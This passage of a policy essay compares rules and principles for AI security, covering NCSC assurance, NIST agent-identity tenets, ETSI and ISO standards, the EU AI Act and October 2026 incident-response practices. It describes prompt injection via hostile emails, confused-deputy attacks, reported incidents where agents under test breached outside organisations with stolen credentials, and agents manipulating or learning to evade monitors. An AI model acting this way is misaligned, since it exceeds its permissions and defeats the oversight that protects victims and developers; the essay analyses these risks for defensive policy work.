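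Vendors may also change the low-level claims as long as the changes do not weaken the principle, according to BSI's *Inside the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)*. Suppose a vendor wants its agent to arrange meetings, which requires it to send invitations. The vendor could reasonably replace sub-claim A with "the agent can send only meeting invitations to colleagues", because the agent still could not email an outsider. Replacing it with "the agent filters known prompt-injection phrases" would weaken the principle, because attackers can reword their instructions. Competent assessors will disagree about many cases between these two.

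### Findings instead of a pass or fail

The NCSC's main service of this kind is Cyber Resilience Testing. It covers technology connected to the internet or another less trusted network, and tests resistance to *commodity* attacks, which use widely available tools and publicly known weaknesses. The NCSC limited the scope because, it says, trying to make every product withstand a determined, well-funded attacker would cause delays, raise costs and leave buyers with little choice.

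A vendor can assess its own product or hire one of the NCSC's approved private test facilities. The vendor takes the relevant claims from the published documents, adapts them to the product and proposes new ones if needed. The assessors gather evidence for and against each claim. If the evidence rebuts a claim or only partly supports it, the report describes a risk that the product has not been shown to manage, and the buyer has to manage it. In the email example, the report would describe the risk that confidential text might appear in a draft reply.

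BSI emphasises that the scheme sets no minimum level, because customers have different needs. A transport operator may care most about keeping a service running, and a school about confidentiality. A law firm and a bakery would get the same result from a certificate, but after reading the finding about draft replies, the law firm might switch off drafting for messages from outsiders while the bakery might accept the risk.

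BSI also writes that the scheme has no certificates. In Duncan A's account, the NCSC would issue a certificate after an independent assessment, but only to confirm that the assessors followed the proper process. Under either description, nobody certifies that the product is secure. A purchasing manager who saw "NCSC certificate" on a vendor's brochure could easily miss this distinction.

### NIST's tenets for AI agents

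NIST turned to principles for AI agents partly because the standards were immature. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its digital identity work, told a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the agency begins such a project (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, 2026). His team set out the principles as ten tenets in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

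According to Biometric Update, an agent's identity has to be separate from those of the people and systems it works for, and traceable to whoever launched it. If the email agent used the account of an employee named Priya, the log would show only that Priya opened the file, and nobody could tell whether she or the agent had done it. If the agent had its own identity, the log would show that it opened the file on Priya's behalf.

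Besides keeping the agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, the company should involve a person only when the stakes rise, because someone who has to approve everything soon stops paying attention. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which a criminal sends someone login requests until they approve one just to stop the interruptions. An email agent should perhaps ask for approval before it sends a contract, but not before it opens each message. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability also supports limiting these requests.

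NIST also wants organisations to keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try. The model might try to open the payroll file because of an instruction in an email, but ordinary software outside the model should determine whether it can. Finally, the record of the agent's actions should reveal any tampering. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that compromise recording would work well in computers because a clever attacker could erase the evidence. Keeping the record where the agent cannot access it partly addresses this problem.

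The tenets work in combination, and a *confused deputy* attack shows why. In such an attack, an outsider tricks a program into using its own legitimate access on the outsider's behalf. Biometric Update lists four protections that have to work together, which would apply to the email agent as follows:

- *Delegation* establishes whom the agent is acting for and what authority that person has passed on.
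- *Least privilege* keeps the payroll file out of reach if the task does not need it.
- *Policy separation* keeps the access rules outside the model, where a hostile email cannot change them.
- *Deterministic access decisions* give the same request the same answer under the same conditions, however persuasive the email is.

If the company left out delegation, for example, its access software might receive a valid request from an approved agent without detecting that the agent was acting on a stranger's instructions.

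NIST admits that current standards and technology fall short of the tenets, and its August post suggests where. Companies can already use established protocols such as OAuth 2.0 to give their agents short-lived credentials that work only for a particular purpose. Consumer agents are harder, because a shop may not be able to tell a customer from the customer's agent, especially if they share a password. Work on a standard way to link an agent's credentials to its user is at an early stage. NIST also says there may be no standard for deciding how often an agent should ask a person for approval.

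NIST could publish these goals before anyone had a complete way to meet them, but the goals do not give companies a finished product to buy. NIST plans to use the tenets to guide demonstrations with commercial technology, then publish a practice guide with example designs and build details. Meanwhile, it is releasing material and reviewing comments on a rolling basis, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* from NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project. It can therefore revise the guidance without waiting for a fixed consultation period.

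### What the NCSC's model demands of assessors and buyers

Spencer gives his warnings as a supporter of principles-based assurance, and he wrote his report to help the NCSC introduce it. He drew on more than 30 expert interviews, four workshops and reports from a pilot. The scheme was still new at the time, and his evidence is about how people might use it, not whether it reduces breaches.

Spencer's first concern is that assessors have to explain as well as test. In an earlier service for government customers, private laboratories did the testing but NCSC specialists wrote the assessment statements, partly because they knew how each customer would use the product. Under the new model, the laboratory writes the summary, often for many customers it has never met. An assessor may be excellent at attacking an email agent but struggle to explain to a hospital manager what a flaw in the agent's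 draft replies means for patient records. Spencer recommends that laboratories build their own expertise in claims, arguments and evidence, and train vendors and customers in it.

The NCSC's answer is the method's structure, and Duncan A maintains that this formal approach makes evidence-gathering "unambiguous and repeatable". That may be true once everyone has agreed on the claims. Two laboratories could get the same result when measuring whether a device stops within two seconds, but they might still disagree about whether the tree needs a claim about restarting, and that decision could matter more than the measurement.

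Buyers also have to do more work. Someone who could once look for a certificate now has to read an argument, weigh its gaps and compare them with the organisation's own risks. The NCSC wants customers who are not security experts to be able to use the reports, but this aim is not evidence that they can. Spencer recommends testing the reports on real buyers, including in purchases where only some of the competing products have one. That is a good case to test because an inexperienced buyer might choose an untested product whose brochure mentions no risks over one with a report that honestly lists them.

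An assurance argument also depends on how people work. The argument for an email agent might assume that employees read every draft before sending it. If the customer turns this assumption into a rule and punishes anyone who breaks it, employees may keep quiet about the drafts they did not read. The customer would then wrongly believe that the argument still held. Spencer advises customers to adapt the argument to what their employees actually do. This takes more effort than issuing a rule, and a general report written for many customers cannot replace it.

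Assessors may also not be impartial, since vendors usually commission the evaluation. Spencer's interviewees told him that people had "gamed" evaluations under earlier schemes. A vendor who disliked one laboratory's report might also try another laboratory. The NCSC provides some protection by approving test facilities and checking their process. Spencer proposes further safeguards, including a central register of reports and a requirement for each new evaluation to refer to earlier ones on the same product.

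A report can also become misleading when someone discovers a new vulnerability. Duncan A responds that vendors can build the method into their engineering and produce assurance statements continuously. Somebody has to pay for this, however, and Spencer suggests that contracts should fix the price and response time for small updates. He leaves open whether vendors should have to keep their reports current, because requiring this might discourage them from joining.

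Spencer's main warning is that the scheme will fail if enough vendors, laboratories and buyers expect it to and stay away. They all have to invest before they see any benefit, and they remember that earlier schemes did not last. He wants the NCSC to listen for such doubts and respond to them quickly. Small vendors may find the investment especially hard. In comments added to a copy of the NCSC's page, quantum technology specialists warn that small companies will face a very heavy workload unless a shared body helps them. BSI expects most systems sold to the UK government to need some form of principles-based assurance eventually, but reports that no purchasing rule yet requires Cyber Resilience Testing.

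## The case for deciding requirement by requirement

A small vendor that cannot afford to build a claims tree for every part of its product might welcome a plain rule on storing the email agent's credentials. It might also want freedom in how it handles hostile emails, because the available methods are still changing. Deciding requirement by requirement would allow both. Supporters of this approach ask how specific each requirement should be and expect the answer to change as people learn more.

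In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues turn this view into eight questions for policymakers regulating companies that develop the most advanced models. They recommend lighter treatment for systems with smaller and better understood risks. Most of the questions would still be useful to anyone writing a security requirement.

### How specific to be, and who decides

Four of the questions set a ceiling on how specific a requirement should be:

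- *How well do people understand the risk?* A rule aimed at a poorly understood risk may miss it, or cost companies more than necessary. It helps to ask whether experts can describe the chain of events that leads to harm, and whether they agree.
- *Is it clear what would reduce the risk?* The answer depends on whether best practices exist and how much they vary from one company to another.
- *How important is legal certainty?* Companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. However, a long list of technical rules can be harder to follow than a simple principle, so a wish for certainty does not always favour rules.
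- *Do companies already want what the regulator wants?* If they do, they can have more freedom. If they profit from ignoring the risk, they need either an exact rule or close supervision.

For the email agent, a requirement about stolen credentials can be more specific than one about prompt injection. Security teams know what a thief can do with a stolen credential and that a short lifetime limits the damage, so a rule could set the expiry time. They also know how prompt injection works, but the best protection depends on which tools the agent has, so a general requirement could hardly be more specific than "limit what a hostile email can make the agent do".

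The other four questions help decide whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should write the details. Policymakers should consider how much each body knows, how often the text will need updating, and how long each body would take to update it. They should also consider incentives, because a regulator that cares only about avoiding accidents may ignore how its rules hold back innovation, while a standards body dominated by industry may ignore harm to everyone else. Finally, policymakers should ask whether they can supervise the body they choose and take the job back. A regulator might let a standards body write the details, for instance, but keep the power to decide whether meeting the standard counts as meeting the law.

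The questions have no weights, so two officials could answer all eight the same way and still choose different requirements. Schuett and colleagues call their framework "a rather coarse tool" and admit they are substantially uncertain about where particular practices belong.

They apply this approach to nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper. Requirements to test models for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract, they argue, because the methods are immature and the best way to test one model may not suit another. They place security controls in the middle of the spectrum. The effect of these controls depends on how they are implemented, and experts are unsure which attacks on AI are feasible and which defences work. But national security specialists already know a great deal about protecting systems from capable attackers, though some of that knowledge is classified. Regulators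 and standards bodies could use it to write fairly specific requirements.

*Reporting duties* can be "quite specific". Governments know roughly what information they need, and many developers already publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its limits. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information, and a vague duty would let them withhold too much. The regulator can write these requirements itself, because regulators routinely collect information and industry has less influence over them than over standards bodies.

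Even a single practice, such as handling reports of security flaws, may need exact rules for some cases and broader principles for others. In 2023 an ordinary software flaw at OpenAI briefly let some users see other users' chat histories. Companies have well-tested ways of handling reports of such flaws. They promise not to take legal action against the finder, say what they will pay, and let the finder publish after a set number of days. If a researcher instead finds wording that makes a model leak its training data, the developer may not know how to fix it, and publication could help attackers. Schuett and colleagues would write fairly exact rules for the first kind of report. For the second, they would only ask companies to accept the report, respond promptly where they can, and protect the researcher.

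Mixing rules and principles can lead companies to neglect the principles. A company with an exact rule on credentials and a broad principle on hostile emails may put most of its effort into the rule, because auditors can easily spot a breach. Schuett and colleagues propose closely supervising compliance with the principles, perhaps by basing regulators permanently in developers' offices. That might be practical for a handful of developers, but no government could put an official in every company that uses an email agent.

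### The seven assumptions in 2026

Their overall advice in 2024 was to begin mainly with broad principles, supervise developers closely, build up regulators' expertise and add rules as practices matured. They warned against too much detail in voluntary standards as well as in law. They base this advice on seven stated assumptions and accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if some are wrong.

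| Assumption | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks from advanced AI are poorly understood and change quickly. | Largely true of agents' behaviour, as the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise showed. Problems with accounts and permissions are much older and better understood. |
| Many safety practices are still new. | Partly true. Rao and colleagues call best practices for monitoring deployed systems "nascent", but companies can now use published guidance such as ISO/IEC 27090. |
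| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices. | Doubtful for security, where many protections sit outside the model. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. | Probably true, but it varies by risk. A developer bears much of the loss if someone steals its model weights, and less of it if its agent harms a stranger. |
| Regulators lack expertise and information. | Partly true. Government testers can run demanding exercises on advanced agents, but Mueller and Yoo describe agencies struggling to compete with AI salaries. |
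| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules. | Unproven, because judging also takes detailed criteria. |
| Developers can cope with uncertain requirements. | Plausible for the largest developers, but not for small vendors or most companies that deploy AI. |

The assumption about innovation is strongest for work on the model itself, because large developers employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. But the email agent's most dependable protections are its limited account, the gateway that checks its requests and the log it cannot alter. A cloud provider or an identity specialist could improve these without seeing the model's weights. Schuett and colleagues themselves note that the national security community has experience with threats that many companies have never faced. Security rules could therefore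 be more specific than their general advice suggests.

They also acknowledge that misaligned incentives can be used to argue for either side. A company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle honestly may also look for loopholes in a rule. This is a good reason for supervision, but a weak reason to prefer one kind of requirement over the other.

Judging a security measure may not be much easier than writing a requirement for it. An official who could not design a gateway can still send it a forbidden request and see what happens, but someone has to decide which requests to try and what counts as a failure. The NCSC ended up writing testable claims beneath its principles for this reason. If every regulator has to do the same, principles will save less drafting than their supporters hope.

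The last assumption matters most for ordinary companies. A developer worth billions can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "safe and secure" requires, and can discuss the answer with its regulator, but a hospital that has just bought an email agent may have nobody to ask. If thousands of hospitals and firms each have to interpret the same principle, it may be cheaper for one body to interpret it for all of them.

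### When a rule pays for itself

Louis Kaplow's 1992 article on the economics of legal rules compares rules with what he calls "standards", which are close to what security people call principles. For Kaplow, the main difference is when somebody works out what the law requires. Officials who write a rule do this once, before anyone acts, and pay for the research and drafting. If they write a principle instead, each organisation has to work out what it means, perhaps with paid advice, and a regulator or court may have to do so again afterwards.

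A rule costs more than a principle at the start but less each time someone applies it. The more often the same situation arises, the stronger the case for a rule. When situations are rare or vary widely, officials writing rules could spend a lot of money answering questions that hardly anyone will ask. Principles also have a hidden drawback, because some organisations will find advice on applying them too expensive and will guess instead.

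The following illustration adapts this reasoning to AI security, with invented figures. A rule costs R to write. It applies to N organisations, stays useful for T years, and saves each organisation s per year in staff time and consultants' fees. It pays for itself when

R < N × T × s

Suppose the rule costs $2 million to write and saves each organisation $20,000 a year. If 200 companies deploy email agents, the savings total $4 million a year and cover the cost in six months. If the rule applies only to five frontier developers, the savings total $100,000 a year and take 20 years to cover the cost. Few people would expect a detailed rule about AI agents to stay useful that long. A rule that stays useful for two years would have to apply to more than 50 organisations to save more than it cost.

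The result for the developers depends heavily on the assumed saving. If each would otherwise spend $400,000 a year interpreting the principle, the five together would recover the cost in one year. A regulator should therefore find out what the organisations currently spend before deciding that five is too few.

The formula also assumes that the rule disappears as soon as it stops being useful. Real rules often stay in force. Suppose the rule requires a filter for known prompt-injection phrases and works for two years, until attackers routinely reword their instructions. Let L be the number of years the rule remains in force after going stale, and h each organisation's yearly loss during that time, including the cost of the filter and the expected damage from attacks that better protection could have prevented. The rule is now worthwhile when

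R < N × (T × s − L × h)

With a two-year useful life and a yearly loss of $30,000 per organisation from the stale rule, the totals are:

| Years in force after going stale | 200 deployers | 5 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gain of $6 million | Loss of $1.8 million |
| 1 | Break-even | Loss of $1.95 million |
| 2 | Loss of $6 million | Loss of $2.1 million |

In the first calculation, 200 deployers were easily enough to justify the rule, but one stale year removes the whole gain and a second turns it into a large loss. Spreading the cost over more companies would not help, because once the rule has been stale for more than 16 months, each company has lost more than it saved, and every additional company adds to the total loss. With 2,000 deployers and two stale years, the loss would be $42 million.

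A rule that many organisations follow therefore needs an owner who can replace it quickly. Paying $2 million for a completely new rule every two years would be worthwhile for the 200 deployers, provided the replacement arrived on time. ISO/IEC 27090 spent four years in preparation, which suggests that replacements would often be late. An expiry date is a cheaper safeguard. If nobody renews the rule, companies lose its convenience and go back to the principle behind it, but they can stop paying for a useless filter.

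More frequent checks would not solve this problem. ETSI (2026), the European telecommunications standards body, argues that traditional audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing, and it has published a method for automated, continuous assessment. This method could show every day that the phrase filter is running, but somebody would still have to ask whether companies need the filter.

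The illustration leaves out harm to outsiders and the benefit to buyers of being able to compare products, both of which could be large. Including them would often strengthen the case for a good rule, though including harm to outsiders would also make an outdated rule look worse. For the email agent, the calculation favours an exact rule on credential lifetimes, because many organisations can use it and it should go out of date slowly. It favours a principle on hostile emails, at least until the protection against them stabilises.

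### From the UK code to a European standard

The UK has already turned one set of AI security principles into a formal standard. The government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, after a consultation the previous summer in which each principle had the support of 83% to 90% of respondents. The code built on guidelines that the NCSC had published in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. The government planned from the start to use the code as the basis for a global standard at ETSI.

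ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) exists as both a technical specification (TS 104 223, April 2025) and a European Standard (EN 304 223). ETSI adopted the European Standard on 8 December 2025, just over ten months after the UK code. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

The code and the European Standard both have 13 principles with 72 detailed provisions beneath them. The second principle, to design an AI system for security as well as functionality and performance, would on its own give the company with the email agent little to act on. The sixth main provision under it is more useful, because it requires developers and operators to apply least privilege. Whenever an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, they must make sure that its permissions on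 those systems are "only provided as required for functionality" and that someone has assessed the risk.

The provision's wording did not change between the voluntary code and the European Standard, so the company still has to decide what the agent's function requires. All the added detail is in the material around the provision.

| Text | Date | What it adds to the provision on permissions |
|---|---|---|
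| UK code | January 2025 | A voluntary requirement on developers and on organisations that deploy AI |
| ETSI's implementation guide, TR 104 128 | May 2025 | Examples of how to meet it |
| EN 304 223 | December 2025 | The status of a European Standard, a link to roles under the EU's AI Act, and a reference to a separate document on assessing conformity |

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is 74 pages long and has a section of examples for every provision, while the European Standard itself is 16 pages. Keeping the examples separate lets ETSI revise them as attacks change without reopening the requirement. It also means that, as with NIST's overlays, two vendors can both claim to follow the text and still give their agents very different permissions.

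Companies can use the links to the AI Act to identify which legal role they may have. For example, a company that deploys the email agent can be a "deployer" under the Act, and may become a "provider" if it changes the system. These role descriptions help a company find its legal duties, but they do not create a presumption of conformity.

The later version is less demanding in one respect. In April, ETSI listed 21 other documents as necessary for applying the specification, including the second draft of a NIST framework and a beta version of OpenAI's safety policy. A strict reader might have wondered whether compliance depended on another company's unfinished document. In December, ETSI kept the same documents only as background reading, so an assessor can now judge conformity from the standard alone, as far as its wording allows.

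The provisions vary greatly in how much they leave to judgment. Developers who share parts of a model must publish cryptographic hashes for those parts. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so a customer can quickly check whether a downloaded model is the one the developer released. The provision on confidential training data and model weights requires only "proportionate protections". Another requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks. If David C is right that language models may never have a complete fix for prompt injection, nobody can satisfy this provision literally, and assessors will have to decide how much resistance is enough.

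The precise rule on hashes fits the advice of Schuett and colleagues well, because hashing is an old technique with a clear purpose. The vague wording on model weights fits less well, because by 2024 Schuett and colleagues could already point to fairly prescriptive guidelines for protecting weights. Gekker and colleagues also want measurable requirements for this. A revision could make the provision on weights more exact and leave the one on permissions alone. The UK government plans to update its code to match ETSI's text, so any such change should eventually reach British companies that still follow the code.

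### Requirements that became less specific

Requirements do not always become more exact over time. US nuclear regulators began with detailed rules meant to keep the risk of a reactor meltdown acceptably low. From the 1990s, according to Schuett and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles because the rules had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and seemed too burdensome. That accident happened in 1979, so it cannot explain the timing by itself. The commission's maintenance rule, which took effect in 1996, for example, requires plant operators to set performance goals for important equipment and monitor the results, but largely lets them choose the maintenance methods.

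Supporters of principles for AI should be careful with this example. As Schuett and colleagues point out, the US military developed nuclear technology first, so regulators initially knew more than industry did, whereas AI regulators know less. By the 1990s, American plants had also been running for decades, and engineers had long records of how pumps and valves failed. The commission could give operators more freedom because it could measure whether their equipment worked. The usual argument for applying principles to AI agents is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. If regulators also cannot measure the results, they would be giving companies the same freedom with much less protection.

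The US government recently loosened a software security requirement too. From 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required federal agencies to get statements from their software suppliers confirming that the suppliers followed secure development practices drawn from NIST guidance. The government later produced a common form for these statements. In January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement in memorandum M-26-05, objecting that the policy was burdensome and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies now decide how to check their suppliers based on risk, and can still ask for the form.

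The change affected the proof agencies had to collect, and NIST's advice on secure software development remained available. A regulator can therefore make a security requirement exact and leave the form of evidence open, or do the reverse. For the email agent, an agency might require credentials that expire within 15 minutes but accept a test result, a settings file or an independent report as proof.

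Kaplow's reasoning also shows what the government gave up. A common form works well when many suppliers sell to many agencies, because they can all reuse the same answers. If agencies learned little about the software's security from the form, they have lost little by dropping it. But a supplier that sells to ten agencies may now receive ten different sets of questions, and each agency needs someone who can judge the answers.

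## How quickly security requirements for AI go out of date

The secure development practices behind OMB's requirement for supplier statements were still current when OMB withdrew it. An AI security requirement, however, can go out of date before a company applies it. The earlier break-even calculation assumed that a rule would stay useful for two years. The record of 2025 and 2026 is a better guide to how quickly AI requirements arrive and which parts of them last.

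### How long a standard takes to arrive

*Standards lag* is the time between when a threat or technology becomes known and when a usable standard covers it. Measuring it requires three dates: when somebody first named the threat, when an official body first gave advice on it, and when assessors first had a standard they could check a company against.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and the NCSC and its partners mentioned the attack in their November 2023 guidelines. The first standard to cover it was probably ETSI's EN 304 223. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and published it on 15 January 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. The risks the standard addresses include indirect prompt injection, which arrives in an email or on a web page, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026).

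Agent identity, the ability to tell which agent acted, for whom and with what authority, is harder to date. A group within the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that develops login standards, published a white paper on AI and identity on 7 October 2025 as a call to action (OpenID Foundation, 2026). But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) mentions an older publication by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that listed identity spoofing among the threats to autonomous agents. The first official guidance on today's agents may be a joint document from five countries' security agencies. It covers privilege and accountability risks, which overlap with identity, as Edwards (2026) reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*.

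| Threat | Threat named | First official guidance | Assessable standard | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2022 | November 2023 at the latest | December 2025 (EN 304 223) | About three years |
| Agents without a clear identity | October 2025 at the latest | April 2026 (five-country guidance), then October 2026 (NIST's tenets) | None specific to agents | 14 months so far |

Two threats are too few for an average, and the first lag depends on what "usable" means, since no company can currently meet ETSI's provision on adversarial attacks in full. Four years after the attack was named, buyers still have no requirement that a vendor can definitely pass or fail.

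The history of ISO/IEC 27090 gives some idea of how long each stage of writing a standard takes. Work began in 2022, and BSI released a draft for comment on 16 April 2025. The final draft entered the approval stage on 12 March 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards body. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) gives 14 October as the publication date. Experts therefore worked on the text for more than two years before the public saw it, and the remaining stages took another 18 months. Members mostly vote yes or no on a final draft, so by March it was too late to add much. In July, agents under test at AI companies attacked outside organisations. The standard was published three months later and had little chance of reflecting what anyone had learned from the attacks.

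ISO/IEC 27090 is finished, but the European standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. NIST has two relevant projects, the overlays and a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The profile is still a preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025).

| Document | Latest dated step | What it offers a company in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published 14 October 2026 | Guidance to use alongside ISO/IEC 27001, but no certificate |
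| NIST's AI overlays | A concept paper and an outline of one overlay out of five | Explanations to borrow for existing controls |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; comments closed 30 January 2026 | A voluntary aid to planning |
| prEN 18282 | Working draft in early 2026, with completion due by the end of the year | No presumption of conformity until the Commission accepts the finished standard |

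ISO presents ISO/IEC 27090 as a complement to existing security standards, and it helps a team see where its ordinary measures fall short. But a company cannot use any of these four documents to prove to a customer that its email agent is secure.

### NIST's work on agents in 2026

NIST moved faster on agents, partly because it did not try to write a standard. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public for information about securing agents, with replies due by 9 March. On 5 February another part of NIST released a concept paper on agent identity. On 17 February NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agent security and identity.

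In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues mostly asked questions, such as how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task. They planned to build on existing technology, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. That protocol relied on OAuth 2.1, a set of rules for granting access that was still a draft, so a company that waited for every layer to become a finished standard would have waited a long time.

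NIST published its ten tenets on 27 October, less than nine months after the concept paper. In February, Booth and colleagues had limited the project to agents inside an organisation and excluded agents from untrusted outside sources, but according to Biometric Update, the tenets also cover consumer uses. By mid-November, NCCoE had also released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. The practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

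Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* was premature in describing the February launch as the moment when agent risk became a compliance obligation. By the end of the year, NIST had published goals, questions and advice, all of which a company could ignore without breaking any rule. The executive order of September also changed "AI agents" to "SI agents" and CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A contract that copied NIST's terms in February would have had outdated wording by autumn, although the security problem was the same.

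### The incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October, about three months after the July incidents, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing. The National Law Review summary groups them into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation to respond. | Use each computing environment only once. Run drills, and bring in independent auditors. |
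| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Watch the model, the software around it, the computer and the network. Attack the monitors to find their weaknesses. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Stop the unwanted activity. | Save the model's weights and logs. Pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent reached. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. | Rebuild from trusted copies. Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it. |
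| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information with the public. | Tell third parties whose systems the agent used on the way to its target. Report near-misses too. |

The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. They therefore suggest *canaries*, decoys placed where no legitimate task would take the agent. An agent that touches one has left its permitted area, so a canary can reveal this even if every other monitor missed it. The agencies also warn against trusting monitors too much, because many are themselves language models and text in an agent's output might manipulate them.

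For agents that misbehave during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which means using procedures that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect. This has no real equivalent in ordinary incident response. If a developer keeps training an agent and penalises it whenever a monitor detects it using a stolen credential, the agent might learn to stop using stolen credentials, or it might learn to use them in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

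The agencies had started work before the three-month period. According to ExecutiveGov, the White House had called for work on AI incidents in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May 2026. The practices took about 15 months, counted from the Action Plan. The agencies could also adapt NIST's general guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues had rewritten in March 2025.

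The previous edition of that guide, from August 2012, remained NIST's official advice for more than twelve years. The new edition will probably not last as long. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST already plans to update it for AI, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. Participants in the May workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The steps of preparing, detecting, responding and recovering still make sense, but a team may no longer have time to meet between detecting a problem and responding to it.

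### Who the October practices leave out

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. By the article's count, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half involved an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so the practices were not written for them.

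According to the article, OpenAI notified the Australian government of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its model Gemini had breached three companies. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. A victim that did so would have had six days after OpenAI's notice to save its logs from the day of the breach, and would have lost them before Google's confirmation.

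The article also criticises the list of things to monitor for leaving out the identity systems that issue an agent's credentials. A company whose systems an agent has entered may not be able to see the agent's records, but it can check its own login records, which the agent did not write. The developer can revoke only the credentials it controls, so if the agent obtained a valid access token for a victim's file store, the victim has to cancel it.

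Some of this criticism goes too far. The eighth practice asks developers to notify third parties, including those that were not the agent's final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. The agencies also tell developers to revoke credentials. NIST published its identity tenets eleven days later, so the government had not overlooked identity, though the October practices alone offer little help with monitoring it. The author's company has a commercial interest in persuading ordinary businesses that they need more monitoring.

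The objection about the audience is stronger. If an agent has opened a hospital's records, the hospital needs to know how long to keep its logs, whom to call and which tokens to cancel. The developer's voluntary duty to get in touch does not cover any of this. The agencies could be specific and quick because they wrote for a handful of developers, but they left a much larger group to work from general security advice.

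### Europe's duties and its missing standards

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems can apply before the harmonised standards are ready. Companies then have to comply without the legal presumption of conformity that following those standards would give them.

An agent that only summarises and drafts email would probably not count as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal treatment depends on where it works, what it does and whose rights it affects, and much less on how it is built. If the company also uses the same agent to rank job applications that arrive by email, it is using the agent for recruitment, which the Act treats as high-risk. The company must then show, among other things, that the system has adequate cybersecurity, and prEN 18282 is meant to explain how.

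When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies aimed to finish the standards in the fourth quarter. Even on that schedule, companies would have faced two to five months of duties without finished standards. In July the EU postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

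The gap for a recruitment agent now looks like this:

| If the standard is ready by | Under the old deadline | Under the new deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | 5 months late | 11 months early |
| 30 June 2027 | 11 months late | 5 months early |
| 31 December 2027 | 17 months late | 1 month late |

"Ready" here means listed in the Official Journal. In early 2026 prEN 18282 had not yet gone out for public comment. ISO/IEC 27090 took 18 months from that stage to publication. If prEN 18282 went out for comment in mid-2026 and took as long, it would appear at the end of 2027, just after the new deadline. To shorten the process, the standards bodies have agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the comment stage, and the Commission will assess drafts before that stage begins.

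The EU has formally closed the gap, mostly by postponing the legal duties. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but job applicants must wait another 16 months for the protection those duties were meant to provide.

Even a standard published on time may be out of date on agents. Nannini and colleagues report that researchers' detailed catalogues of attacks on agents came too late for the drafting of prEN 18282, so the working documents did not yet reflect them. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the planned standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. By early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents. Providers of agents therefore had to work from principles, relying on the Act itself, the draft standards and their own judgement.

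Nannini and colleagues nevertheless think any standard will have to address how to limit a tool-using agent's privileges in the software around the model. They can predict this one requirement from the law and the nature of the problem, without knowing which attacks will be common in 2028.

### What ages and what lasts

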